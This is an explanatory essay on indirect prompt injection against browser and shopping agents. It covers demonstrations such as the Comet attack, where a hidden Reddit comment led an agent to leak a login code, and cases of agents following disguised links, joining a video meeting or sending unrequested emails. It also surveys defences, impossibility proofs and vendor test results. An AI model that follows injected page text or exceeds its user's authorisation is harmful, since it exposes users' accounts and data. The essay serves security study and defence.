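# How web content and advertising can steer AI agents, and why defending them remains an open problem

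## How agents read web pages and who tries to steer them

A web agent is a language model that carries out tasks for a user by reading web pages and acting on them, for example by clicking, typing, buying things or sending messages. People use these agents to compare products, book travel, answer email and sometimes pay for things. Strangers such as shops, advertisers, reviewers and forum commenters write nearly everything a web agent reads. Some of them want the agent to do something its user never asked for, or to pick their product over a better one, and they can write their pages with the agent in mind. Security researchers treat some of this as an attack, while marketers see other parts of it as their job. The boundary between the two is not entirely clear, and neither is how well anyone can protect an agent from either.

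### One cycle of a web agent

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) divides a browser agent into a user interface, where the person types a request, an agent service, which contains the model, and a browsing environment, which is a browser the service controls. The model only takes in text and images and outputs text. Ordinary software around it fetches pages and clicks on them.

Suppose a user types "Buy me an air purifier for the bedroom, under $200." The software adds this request to the model's context, the single stream of text and images the model works from. The context already contains the developer's instructions, including a list of the actions the model may take and the format for writing them. The model reads all of this and writes an action, such as a search for air purifiers at the user's usual shop. The software runs the search and gets a page back.

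That page can reach the model in several forms. HTML is the source code from which a browser draws the page, and it includes things visitors don't see, such as programmers' comments and elements hidden by the page's styling. The accessibility tree is an outline of headings, links, buttons and labels that browsers produce for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. A screenshot is a picture of what a human visitor would see. Developers can combine these forms, and their choice determines which tricks can work. An agent that gets only screenshots never receives a comment in the source code, but it can still be steered through the image. Zhang and colleagues list an earlier experiment in which researchers changed a web page's pixel values to make a screenshot-based agent take an action they had chosen.

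The software then adds the page to the context, after the user's request. The model processes both and writes its next action, such as opening the third result. The software carries out that action and adds the new page to the context. This repeats until the model reports that it has bought a purifier or stopped trying. By then the context may contain one sentence from the user and many thousands of words written by strangers.

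The model receives the user's request and the product page as one stream of text, and it uses the whole stream to work out what to do next. Developers can mark the page content as untrusted, but those marks are part of the same text, and models do not reliably distinguish commands from data. Some developers have not marked it at all. In August 2025, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib reported in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet, the AI browser from the search company Perplexity, passed part of a web page to its model without separating it from the user's request. Both work for Brave, which makes a rival browser.

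### The air purifier

In the purifier example, the user is logged in to the shop and to an email account in the same browser, so the agent can use both. At the top of the results is a sponsored listing that a manufacturer paid for. Below it is a purifier whose seller has written a polished description, emphasizing peaceful sleep and barely mentioning the price of filters. Another purifier has many customer reviews, and someone has hidden a command in one of them telling any AI system that reads it to open the customer's order history and send it to an outside address.

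Chaikin and Kaul Sahib showed that an agent can obey instructions hidden in a comment on a web page. In their demonstration, a user opened a Reddit post and pressed Comet's button for summarising the page. One comment under the post held instructions behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it. Comet's agent followed the instructions. It looked up the user's email address, requested a one-time login code, opened the user's Gmail, which was already logged in, read the code, and posted both the address and the code as a public reply. An attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account, without the user doing anything after the first click. Browsers have long stopped one site's code from reading another site's data, but that protection did not help here because the agent acted with the user's own access to every account that was logged in.

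People who write for agents in this way have different aims. The writer of the review wants to steal data, in this case an order history, which shows what the user buys, how often, and probably where they live. Another attacker might want to trigger an action, such as ordering ten purifiers or writing to everyone in the user's address book. The manufacturer and the seller only want to skew which purifier the agent chooses. The agent still buys one for under $200, as its user asked.

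Data theft and unwanted actions overlap in practice, since the agent has to act to send the data out. A skewed choice is harder to catch than either. A person or a fixed rule could notice an agent sending an order history to a stranger, because that isn't part of buying a purifier, but buying the wrong purifier looks just like buying the right one.

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, described a similar range of aims when the company released its Atlas browser in October 2025. Willison (2025) quotes his statement in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. Stuckey wrote that some attackers may only want to bias the agent's opinion of a product while it shops, and others may want it to hand over private email or login details. He advised users to let the agent into their accounts mainly for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. He gave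 filling a shopping cart as an example of a fairly safe request. Buying the purifier fits that advice fairly well because it is a narrow task at a shop the user trusts, although the shop did not write the review.

### From hidden command to honest advertisement

Ways of steering an agent fall on a scale, with the hidden command in the review at one end. Researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection. An attacker places text or images in content an agent will read, to make the agent follow someone other than its user. The attack is indirect because the attacker reaches the model only through that content.

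Commands can be hidden from visitors or written into a page's visible text in a matching tone. Zhang and colleagues made both kinds for their collection of test pages. They put some commands in HTML comments and other places visitors don't see. For others, they had a language model rewrite the visible text so that the command fit the page's subject.

The next category is false claims that contain no commands, such as an invented review or a "best seller" label on a purifier that hardly sells. Dark patterns belong roughly alongside these. They are page designs that lead visitors into a choice they did not intend, such as a pre-ticked box for a paid warranty, and they can work without any false statement. Generative engine optimisation comes next. It is the practice of writing web content so that AI systems cite or recommend it, and it ranges from clear prose to pages that no human would want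 to read. Ordinary marketing cues are milder still. They include a truthful "best seller" label, a sponsored tag, a favourable description, and any other feature of a listing that its author hopes will make a sale more likely.

The honest advertisement is at the far end, giving accurate facts in a form the agent can use. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page from a company that sells fraud prevention to online shops, advises them to publish prices, stock levels and other product data in a structured format that software can parse, on the grounds that agents pick products from what they can read. Nobody would call this an attack, but a shop that takes the advice presumably wins some sales from a shop that doesn't, though their products may be equally good.

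Text along the scale varies in whether it gives the agent an order or a reason, and in whether a human visitor would also see it. These do not always change together. Shops openly print commands such as "Order today!", and a seller could hide a true list of specifications where only machines will find it. So a detector that looks for imperative sentences or invisible text will flag harmless pages and miss a false claim written as ordinary visible text. To address part of this problem, Zhang and colleagues added harmless elements that resemble attacks to all their test pages, both malicious and benign, so that a detector could not do well on surface features alone.

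A seller who wants only to skew an agent's choice can use any method on the scale, including a hidden command. A thief has fewer options, because no true statement about an air purifier gives an agent a reason to send off an order history. Researchers have begun to test how far the milder methods move an agent.

### From Bing Chat to Muse

Prompt injection began with users typing text that overrode a chatbot developer's instructions, either to get around a restriction or to make the chatbot reveal them. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection, pointing out that the attacker need not be the user. Developers had begun connecting models to search engines and email, so anyone who could put text where a model would fetch it could now target other people's models. The researchers demonstrated the attack on Bing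 Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, as well as on code-completion tools and applications they had built themselves. Bing Chat could sit in a sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser and read whatever page the user had open. Instructions on that page took effect even when the user could not see them.

The paper by Greshake and colleagues already covered much of the later debate. It described attackers who push poisoned pages up the search rankings, email an AI assistant, or trick a user into pasting text containing an injection. It also described short injections that make the model fetch a longer one. The threats it listed included theft, fraud, injections that spread from mailbox to mailbox like a computer worm, and answers that hide particular sources or carry undisclosed advertising. In the paper's trials, the model sometimes ran new searches for evidence to support a claim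 the attacker had planted. However, Bing Chat could search and talk but not shop, so much of the harm depended on how the user responded to its answers.

The browser agents of 2025 no longer needed that person. Comet and Atlas could act inside a user's accounts, and Stuckey conceded at the launch of Atlas that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem". Willison, a programmer who has followed the subject for years, welcomed the candour but remained sceptical of browser agents in general. Atlas came with a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's credentials. This mode is adequate for research but less useful to someone who wants the agent to order from their own account.

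In 2026, agents with access to users' shop accounts became ordinary consumer products. Meta released an agent called Muse on 8 September, and by 21 October more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada had set one up, according to figures Mark Zuckerberg gave analysts (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of them use it daily. Shopping is the most common use, and the average purchase is over $200. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in the same month for Pro subscribers and opened them to the Plus plan on 2 December. Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*), and Plus users in the United States can complete purchases inside ChatGPT after approving them.

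These agents still make only a small share of purchases. On Forter's network of shops, agent orders in the days around Black Friday 2026 were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season, but that increase could still mean few orders if the 2025 level was very low. The payment company Stripe, which handles purchases for Muse, recorded $20 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, according to *New York Times* figures cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). That is about one two-thousandth of the $40 billion Stripe processed in total over the same shopping days a year earlier. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) likewise puts agents below 1% of transactions. Most people seem willing to take advice from AI but reluctant to let it buy for them. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the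 test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle a transaction.

Sales figures understate how much agents read, though. Southern (2026), in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*, reports that in a month of traffic, most agent requests went to product and search pages rather than checkout. An agent that compares ten purifiers and buys none has still read ten sellers' descriptions, and its advice may decide which one the user then buys without it.

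When agents buy things, they mostly use the same pages as human shoppers. In the week of 23 November, 80% of agent orders on Forter's network went through a shop's ordinary pages, up from 15% in the week of 7 September, when Meta was just releasing Muse. The rest used commerce protocols, in which the shop gives the agent a checkout directly. Meta expects agents to eventually stop navigating sites like humans, and Osmonbekov reports that Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard that would let a customer's agent deal with a shop's agent. Sellers would presumably still write the product descriptions. Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, which gives the agent's maker a financial stake in what it buys.

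### Four views of the problem

People who work on this problem fall into roughly four overlapping camps. Some hold that the flaw lies in how language models work, so designers can limit the damage but not remove the cause. Others expect that training, combined with several layers of safeguards around the model, can make successful attacks rare enough to tolerate. A third group prefers not to rely on the model's judgement at all, and instead sets firm limits on what the agent can do. A fourth regards persuasion as a market problem that will remain after engineers have stopped all hidden commands.

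## The view that the flaw is built into language models and can only be contained

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, warned against treating prompt injection as a new form of SQL injection, as many security professionals had at first. SQL injection is an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old and has a known fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued that prompt injection may never have a fix of that kind and that developers should plan for the risk to remain.

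The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan wrote in January 2026 that resistance to prompt injection "requires fundamental advances in AI science", as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Damianakis and Psounis (2026) report in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct injections, that the field broadly agrees the problem is "not solvable, only containable". They count OpenAI among those who have said so publicly.

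### SQL injection and its cure

SQL is the language most websites use to query their databases. Suppose the shop that sells air purifiers lets customers look up their orders by typing a name. A careless programmer writes the first line below, and a careful one the second.

```
query("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")
query("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", name)
```

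The first line pastes the name into the command and sends the database a single string, in which only the quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. A visitor who types a quotation mark into the name field can therefore end the name early and add their own SQL, for instance to retrieve every customer's orders.

The second line is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the name separately. The database parses the command first, with the question mark standing in for the name, and fills in the name afterwards. By then the structure of the command is fixed, so the database only compares whatever the visitor typed with the customer names it has stored. This works for every input, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

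A language model has no equivalent of the question mark in a parameterized database query, which keeps data separate from instructions. It calculates which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next from its whole context, including both the request and the page. David C writes that "there is only ever 'next token'".

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, write out the step where the two mix. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer updates the model's internal state at a given position with a weighted sum over the positions it can draw on:

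new state = Σ (weight × content) over the request + Σ (weight × content) over the page

Giving everything on the page zero weight would stop every injection, but the agent could no longer read the prices. Unlike a database, which can look up a name without interpreting it, an agent has to interpret a product page, and what it finds there should change what it does next. For example, learning that a purifier needs expensive filters should steer the agent away from it.

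### The confused deputy

David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. In the Comet demonstration, the stranger could not open the victim's Gmail, but their Reddit comment got the agent to open it for them.

Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy by making it check whose authority lies behind each request. That is hard with an agent, because a proposed action such as "open Gmail" looks the same whether the user's words or a stranger's led to it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". The NCSC advises assuming that an attacker who can get text into the model's input can use any tool the model can use, and limiting those tools with fixed rules outside the model. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be the wrong technology for it. David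 C is also wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase. Damianakis and Psounis put the number of possible 50-token injections at about 10^250.

Willison reaches a similar position from what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak its user's secrets. The remedy is to remove one, and the way to send data out is the easiest to remove. The purifier agent has all three, since it can see the order history, read reviews and send email. Willison does not trust protections that rely on AI, because they do not behave the same way every time.

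Defenders can also contain an attack after injection succeeds, by stopping it at a later step. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) treats injection as the first of seven steps. Later steps include gaining privileges, persisting in the system and spreading to other machines.

This advice works better against data theft than against attempts to skew the agent's choices, because a seller who wants the agent to pick a worse purifier doesn't need private data or a way to send anything out.

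### Attempts to build a boundary inside the model

Developers have tried to give models something like the parameterised query anyway. The simplest method is to put untrusted text between special tags, or alter its appearance throughout, and tell the model that text marked this way is only data. David C cites work by Microsoft in which this made injection harder. But Pant and colleagues point out that an attacker can write the same tags into a page, because they are ordinary text. Software can strip forged tags before the text reaches the model, which stops that particular attack.

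However, attackers may not need to forge anything. Chat models receive text in labelled segments called roles, with different labels for a user's message and a web page fetched by a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of these labels. They put different labels on the same passages of web text and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only from the label's effect on that activity.

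The researchers then took user messages from 200 real conversations and labelled them as tool output. If the models had tracked the labels, the probe should have classed nearly all of this text as tool output. Across four open models, it gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool, so the models represented the text by how it sounded rather than by its label. This also mattered for behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the attack worked 2% of the time when the probe rated the injected command least like user text, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like user text. All four models were of moderate size, between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the largest models may track the labels better.

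Another approach trains the model to give some sources priority over others. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks system prompts above user messages and user messages above tool output, and a method called SecAlign trains a model to prefer responses that ignore injected commands. Such training makes the model less likely to obey those commands, but text on a page can still influence its actions. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) cites earlier tests in which attacks on web agents still succeeded more than 80% of the time in many cases, despite fine-tuning or defensive system prompts. Newer models do much better against familiar attacks. When Ye and colleagues tried a standard injection on six OpenAI models, it worked at most 2% of the time on five of them and 26% on the other. A disguised version of the same command worked 56% to 70% of the time, depending on the model.

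Security training can also make an agent more likely to take actions the user didn't request. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) gave an email agent 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause. One email in each pair falsely claimed that the recipient's assistant already had permission to reply, while the other just invited a reply. In one part of the test, the user asked only for a summary, so the agent should have sent nothing. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, replied to 54% of the emails with the false claim and 50% of the others. The same model with SecAlign training replied to 88% and 85%, respectively.

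However, the false claim itself added only three or four percentage points. The system prompt also told the agent to act on its own whenever this was appropriate. So the test mostly shows that both models were bad at judging what the user had authorised, and that training against injections made this worse. Neither model sent any emails when tested on 4,300 ordinary injections from a public contest.

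The most ambitious approach, a design called ASIDE, changes the model's architecture. It transforms the numerical representation of every data token from the first layer on, so that the word "send" in a web page is represented differently from "send" in a request. An attacker cannot forge this difference, because the software applies the transformation regardless of the page's text. Pant and colleagues regard ASIDE as the kind of separation they argue is needed. I am more cautious, because they also note that even perfect knowledge of where a token came from does not stop it from influencing the output. ASIDE reliably marks which tokens are data, but the model still has to learn from examples how to treat them.

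### When hostile text reads as helpful advice

All these methods assume that an attack contains an instruction in the wrong place. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks that fit this assumption poorly. In these attacks, called task-aligned injection, the hostile text is disguised as help with the user's task.

The researchers built a travel site, posted comments and images on it as an attacker would, and gave four web agents tasks such as summarising a page. One comment claimed that the page was out of date and linked to a supposedly newer version. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent of the time, followed the link and left the site it was supposed to read. Another comment promised more complete information in a video meeting. Another agent, Do Browser, joined the meeting with the user's camera and microphone on, reasoning that this would help it "get a better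 summary".

In repeated trials with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each attack succeeded between 80% and 100% of the time. Those models are now old, and the researchers sometimes reworded an attack for a particular model, so the figures are weak evidence of how vulnerable agents are in late 2026. The researchers also observed that Operator was less likely to warn its user or ask for confirmation when the text recommended a step than when it ordered one. That observation is probably more relevant to current agents than the success rates are, although the paper gives no counts for it.

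An honest website may also say that a page is out of date and link to a new one, and an agent that ignored the notice would do its job badly. Whether the notice is an attack depends on who wrote it and whether it is true. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make the same point with an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The sentence is a problem only if the approval is invented. They ran two of Meta's injection detectors on their paired emails, and these scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detectors could hardly have done well without seeing the users' requests, but many filters on incoming content don't see them either.

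This further weakens the comparison with SQL. A parameterised query stops a customer's name from being run as a command, but it does not check that the customer gave their real name. Similarly, even an agent that perfectly separated instructions from data would still have to decide which data to believe.

### What the impossibility proofs establish

Researchers have found no fix for this flaw, and in several papers they try to prove that none exists. These papers prove different things, and most prove less than their titles suggest.

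Pant and colleagues start from a requirement. If two pieces of untrusted text mean the same thing, the model should make the same decisions about refusing and using tools, however the text is spelled or encoded. To meet it by telling trusted text from untrusted text, the model would need internal representations of the two that never overlap. The best possible error rate is

error = ½ × (1 − TV),

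where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Overlap is easy to show at the input, since 62% to 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also appear in users' messages. For the deeper layers, the paper assumes it. The proof then adds that training covers finitely many examples, while an attacker can encode the same meaning in an unlimited number of ways.

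Training alone therefore cannot guarantee that a model will behave correctly on every version of a text. The paper also concludes that the model must fail on some version, but this does not follow, because a model can behave correctly on inputs it never saw in training. For example, a model that never used tools would meet the requirement on every version. There may also be less variety to learn than the proof implies. Damianakis and Psounis hypothesise that most effective injections come from a small number of recurring techniques. The theorem also does not cover systems in which a separate program authorises the actions.

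Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a program that rewrites each prompt before the model sees it. They assume that every prompt has a danger score and that a prompt is safe below some threshold. They also assume that the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it does not fall into separate pieces. They prove that such a program cannot do all of the following:

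- rewrite similar prompts in similar ways (continuity)
- leave safe prompts unchanged
- make every prompt safe

The proof assumes that the rewriting is continuous, which means that the set of prompts it leaves unchanged includes its own edge. That set contains all the safe prompts, so it must also contain prompts at the edge of the safe region, which score exactly at the threshold. The program therefore passes these through unchanged. A computer proof checker has verified the mathematics. A prompt exactly at the threshold is not very dangerous, however, and to show that clearly dangerous prompts also survive the rewriting, the researchers must assume that the danger score rises steeply near that edge. The theorem does not cover training, changes to the architecture, checks on the output, or filters that simply reject a prompt, and these include most of the defences that developers use.

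*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can get a harmful prompt past a filter that has less computing power than the model it protects. The attacker hides the prompt in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not. Filters are usually weaker than the model because they have to be inexpensive to run. The result doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but such a filter costs more to run.

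On the output side, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, ask when a program can block every forbidden output of a model and allow every permitted one. If the model can produce any finite text, such a guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text violates it. A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable, but "never output a program that does harm when someone runs it" is undecidable, so any guard for that rule will be wrong about infinitely many texts. Those texts can still be a tiny share of what a model writes in practice, and they state that their result sets no minimum on the average error. They also show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a fixed list of forbidden actions if it sees every action and can stop it. This covers a rule such as "never email an address outside the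 user's contacts", but not "never buy a purifier the user would regret".

I find the argument by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian the most convincing, partly because it requires so few assumptions. Two situations can look identical to an agent handling a refund. In one, the head of department approved the refund, and in the other an attacker made the approval up. If the agent pays with probability p, it pays the attacker with probability p and wrongly refuses the honest claimant with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. Training can't change this while the two situations look the same, but checking with the head of department does, because the agent can then tell them apart. The theorem doesn't establish how often an agent faces such a pair and has no practical way to check.

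### People can be fooled too

That last proof is not specific to language models, since a human assistant who received the same email would face the same choice. An obvious objection is that people have no built-in separation between instructions and data either. They read a boss's request and a stranger's letter with the same brain, yet offices still function.

Schneier and Raghavan would answer that people are much better than language models at noticing when a request makes no sense. Their example, in an essay on Schneier on Security, is a restaurant worker who would notice something was wrong if a drive-through customer asked for the contents of the cash drawer. But I think the objection is right that the lack of a boundary does not by itself show how often an agent will fail. The objection also fits the NCSC's advice quite well. Companies know that someone can deceive their staff, so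 they limit what each employee can sign for.

A related objection is that a flaw without a complete fix may still become rare. Buffer overflow attacks, in which data spills into memory where the computer may run it as code, are one precedent. According to Pant and colleagues, programmers took about three decades to bring them under control, using a series of partial defences that attackers kept finding ways around. Together these defences made attacks much harder, and newer programming languages eventually removed the flaw from programs written in them. SQL injection is a poorer precedent because it did have a complete fix. Even with that fix, David C notes, attacks peaked around 2010, after a decade of breaches, before better defaults made them uncommon on websites.

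Willison has conceded part of this objection. In June 2026 he described a public challenge in which people emailed an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 to try to extract a secret. All 6,000 attempts failed, and he accepted that the labs' training appeared to make these attacks much harder. In August, Anthropic published a test it had commissioned from an outside firm, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in Claude Code, a programming agent. Even if those attempts had been independent random samples of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. The uncertainty is larger because the attempts came from only 72 scenarios.

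Willison still advises against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed where 6,000 attempts failed. He had predicted that in 2026 coding agents would suffer a security disaster comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. After reading Anthropic's results, he asked for more independent confirmation and wrote that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong".

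## The view that training and layered safeguards can make attacks rare enough

Anthropic and OpenAI offer browser agents to the public even though both admit that they have not solved prompt injection. In November 2025, while opening its Chrome extension to more customers, Anthropic called injection "far from a solved problem". A month later, OpenAI predicted in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that injection, like online scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

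These developers therefore accept much of the NCSC's argument but draw a different conclusion. People still use bank cards even though banks have never eliminated card fraud, because fraud is fairly rare and banks can usually absorb the loss. An agent might likewise be worth using if nearly all attacks failed and the few that succeeded did little damage. Developers try to lower the success rate by training the model, checking pages before the model acts on them, and checking the model's chosen actions before the software carries them out.

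### Training against simulated attacks

Anthropic trains its models to resist injection using reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model's successful attempts and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The company plants injections in simulated web content that the model works through. The model earns a reward when it recognises the planted instructions and refuses to follow them, including when they sound urgent or official.

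A model trained like this learns most directly from the attacks in its training, so the developer needs a good supply of them. Anthropic reported in its November post that human researchers were consistently better than automated systems at inventing new attacks. OpenAI has relied more on automation. Its December post describes a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to attack the Atlas agent.

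The attacker writes a candidate injection and sends it to a simulator, which predicts how the Atlas agent would behave after reading it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker reads the record, revises the injection and tries again several times before settling on a final version. It learns from whether its attacks succeed. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because success can come very late. Some attacks led the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, and a method that needed feedback at every step would have had little to learn from.

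In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker placed an email in a user's inbox that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email during the task and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

Once the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it, prioritizing attacks that currently work. Its engineers also study the records for weaknesses outside the model, such as gaps in monitoring or in the model's safety instructions. If criminals develop their own technique, the company can feed it into the same cycle. One round had just produced a newly trained model for all Atlas users.

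OpenAI hopes to stay ahead of criminals because it can see the agent's private reasoning, knows its own defences, and has more computing power to search for attacks. Its automated attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. However, the post gives no attack success rates from before or after the update, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much a round of the cycle achieves.

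In its November post, Anthropic reported tests in which an automated attacker that combined known techniques had 100 attempts in each environment. Against four models without added safeguards, it succeeded 8.0% to 13.8% of the time. The safeguards shipped with the first version of the extension reduced that range only to 7.6% to 11.1%, while improved safeguards reduced it to between 1.4% and 2.4%. Without safeguards, the best-trained model, Opus 4.5, had a rate a little over half that of the worst model. The improved safeguards cut every model's rate by at least four-fifths, so most of the gain came from outside the model. Anthropic still described a 1% attack success rate as a meaningful risk.

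### Detectors on either side of the model

An input probe checks incoming content for injected instructions before the model acts on it. An action classifier checks the agent's proposed actions and blocks any that look dangerous. In the purifier example, the probe would check the customer reviews and might flag the one with the hidden command. If the probe missed it and the model followed the command, the action classifier could still block the email, since sending an order history to a stranger is not part of a shopping task.

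Companies rarely describe their detectors in detail, but Zhang and colleagues published BrowseSafe's design, its test results and the model itself, which anyone can download from Perplexity. BrowseSafe scans the output of any tool that can return outside content, such as a web page or an email. It checks the raw page and ignores the agent's summaries, because an attacker may already have influenced them. It splits long pages into pieces, checks them in parallel, and flags the whole page if any piece looks suspicious. The software then replaces the page with a notice that it blocked the content. The notice leaves out the attack itself so that the agent does not follow it while explaining the danger, and so that the attacker learns nothing from the agent's output.

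The researchers built the BrowseSafe detector by training a mid-sized open model on about 11,000 web pages, some with injections and some without. Earlier versions mostly memorised words common in attacks. Performance on realistic pages depended on training with harmless pages that resembled malicious ones. On 3,680 test pages, BrowseSafe caught 84.1% of the malicious ones, and 97.8% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines those two figures, was 0.904, against 0.863 for the best general-purpose model in the comparison, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. BrowseSafe took under a second, while Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36 seconds, far too slow for an agent that may open dozens of pages.

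The comparison somewhat favors BrowseSafe, because its training pages came from the same process as the test pages. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the other models would match or beat it after the same training. They also withheld certain pages from training to test how well the method handled unfamiliar ones. Performance did not drop on unfamiliar websites, but the F1 score fell to 0.863 on unfamiliar types of attack and to 0.788 when attackers put the command in an unfamiliar part of the page. The last result matters most in practice, since the attacker decides where the command goes. BrowseSafe also reads only text, so it would miss a command inside an image.

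A detector that misses about one attack in six is not much protection by itself. Developers hope to do better by stacking layers. The chance that an attack passes both a probe and an action classifier is

P(both miss) = P(probe misses) × P(classifier misses, given that the probe missed).

Suppose the probe and the classifier each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. But if they miss the same attacks, 10% get past both, and the second layer adds nothing.

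Anthropic designed its two layers to fail independently by having one inspect incoming data and the other outgoing actions. This makes an attacker's job harder, because the text must not look like an injected command and the resulting action must not look dangerous. However, some attacks can meet both conditions. For example, the false notice in *Mind the Web* that a page was out of date asked only for a click on a link, which a probe and a classifier could easily both let through. Whether the two layers fail independently therefore has to be measured rather than inferred from their position in the software.

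### Anthropic's browser test

The most detailed public results for a browser agent with both layers come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. A system card is the safety and performance report a developer releases with a new model. Anthropic built 129 test environments that its models had never seen in training, each containing an attack by a professional red-teamer, a security specialist who attacks a system to test it. It chose environments where the agent always sees the attack, either in a screenshot or in a page's text. The attacker made 10 attempts in each environment, and a program checked whether the injection had worked.

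Anthropic tested the models in Claude Cowork, its agent for office tasks, first with no safeguards and then in "auto mode", which combines input probes with an action classifier. "Thinking" in the table means the model wrote out its reasoning before acting.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments breached, no safeguards | Successful attempts, both layers | Environments breached, both layers |
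|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, thinking | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8, no thinking | 17.8% | 60 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5, thinking | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5, thinking | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 4.30% | 15 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 1.01% | 7 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

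The table suggests that the safeguards deserve more of the credit for the zero than Opus 5 does, although The Decoder, a technology news site, ran a headline suggesting that the model may have solved injection in browsers. Mythos 5 also scored zero with both layers on, but nearly a third of attacks on it succeeded without them. About 400 of the 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 without the safeguards, and one succeeded with them. That is a remarkable reduction, but a zero against one set of attacks does not rule out that a better attacker could succeed. Anthropic did not publish browser results for either layer alone, so the test cannot show whether the layers fail independently.

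Anthropic also tested coding agents and computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through its windows and menus. Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. These tests used probes but not the action classifier. The table gives success rates per attempt, with thinking on.

| Model | Coding, model alone | Coding, with probes | Computer use, model alone | Computer use, with probes |
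|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.82% | 0.46% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 2.25% | 1.46% |

More capable models were not always more robust. Mythos 5 belonged to Anthropic's most capable class of models at the time, but it resisted attacks in the browser far less well than Sonnet 5, a smaller and cheaper model. Sonnet 5 was the least robust of the three newer models at computer use. Newer models were not always more robust either. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. Thinking helped Opus 4.8 resist attacks in some coding tests but was associated with a much higher rate of successful attacks in the browser.

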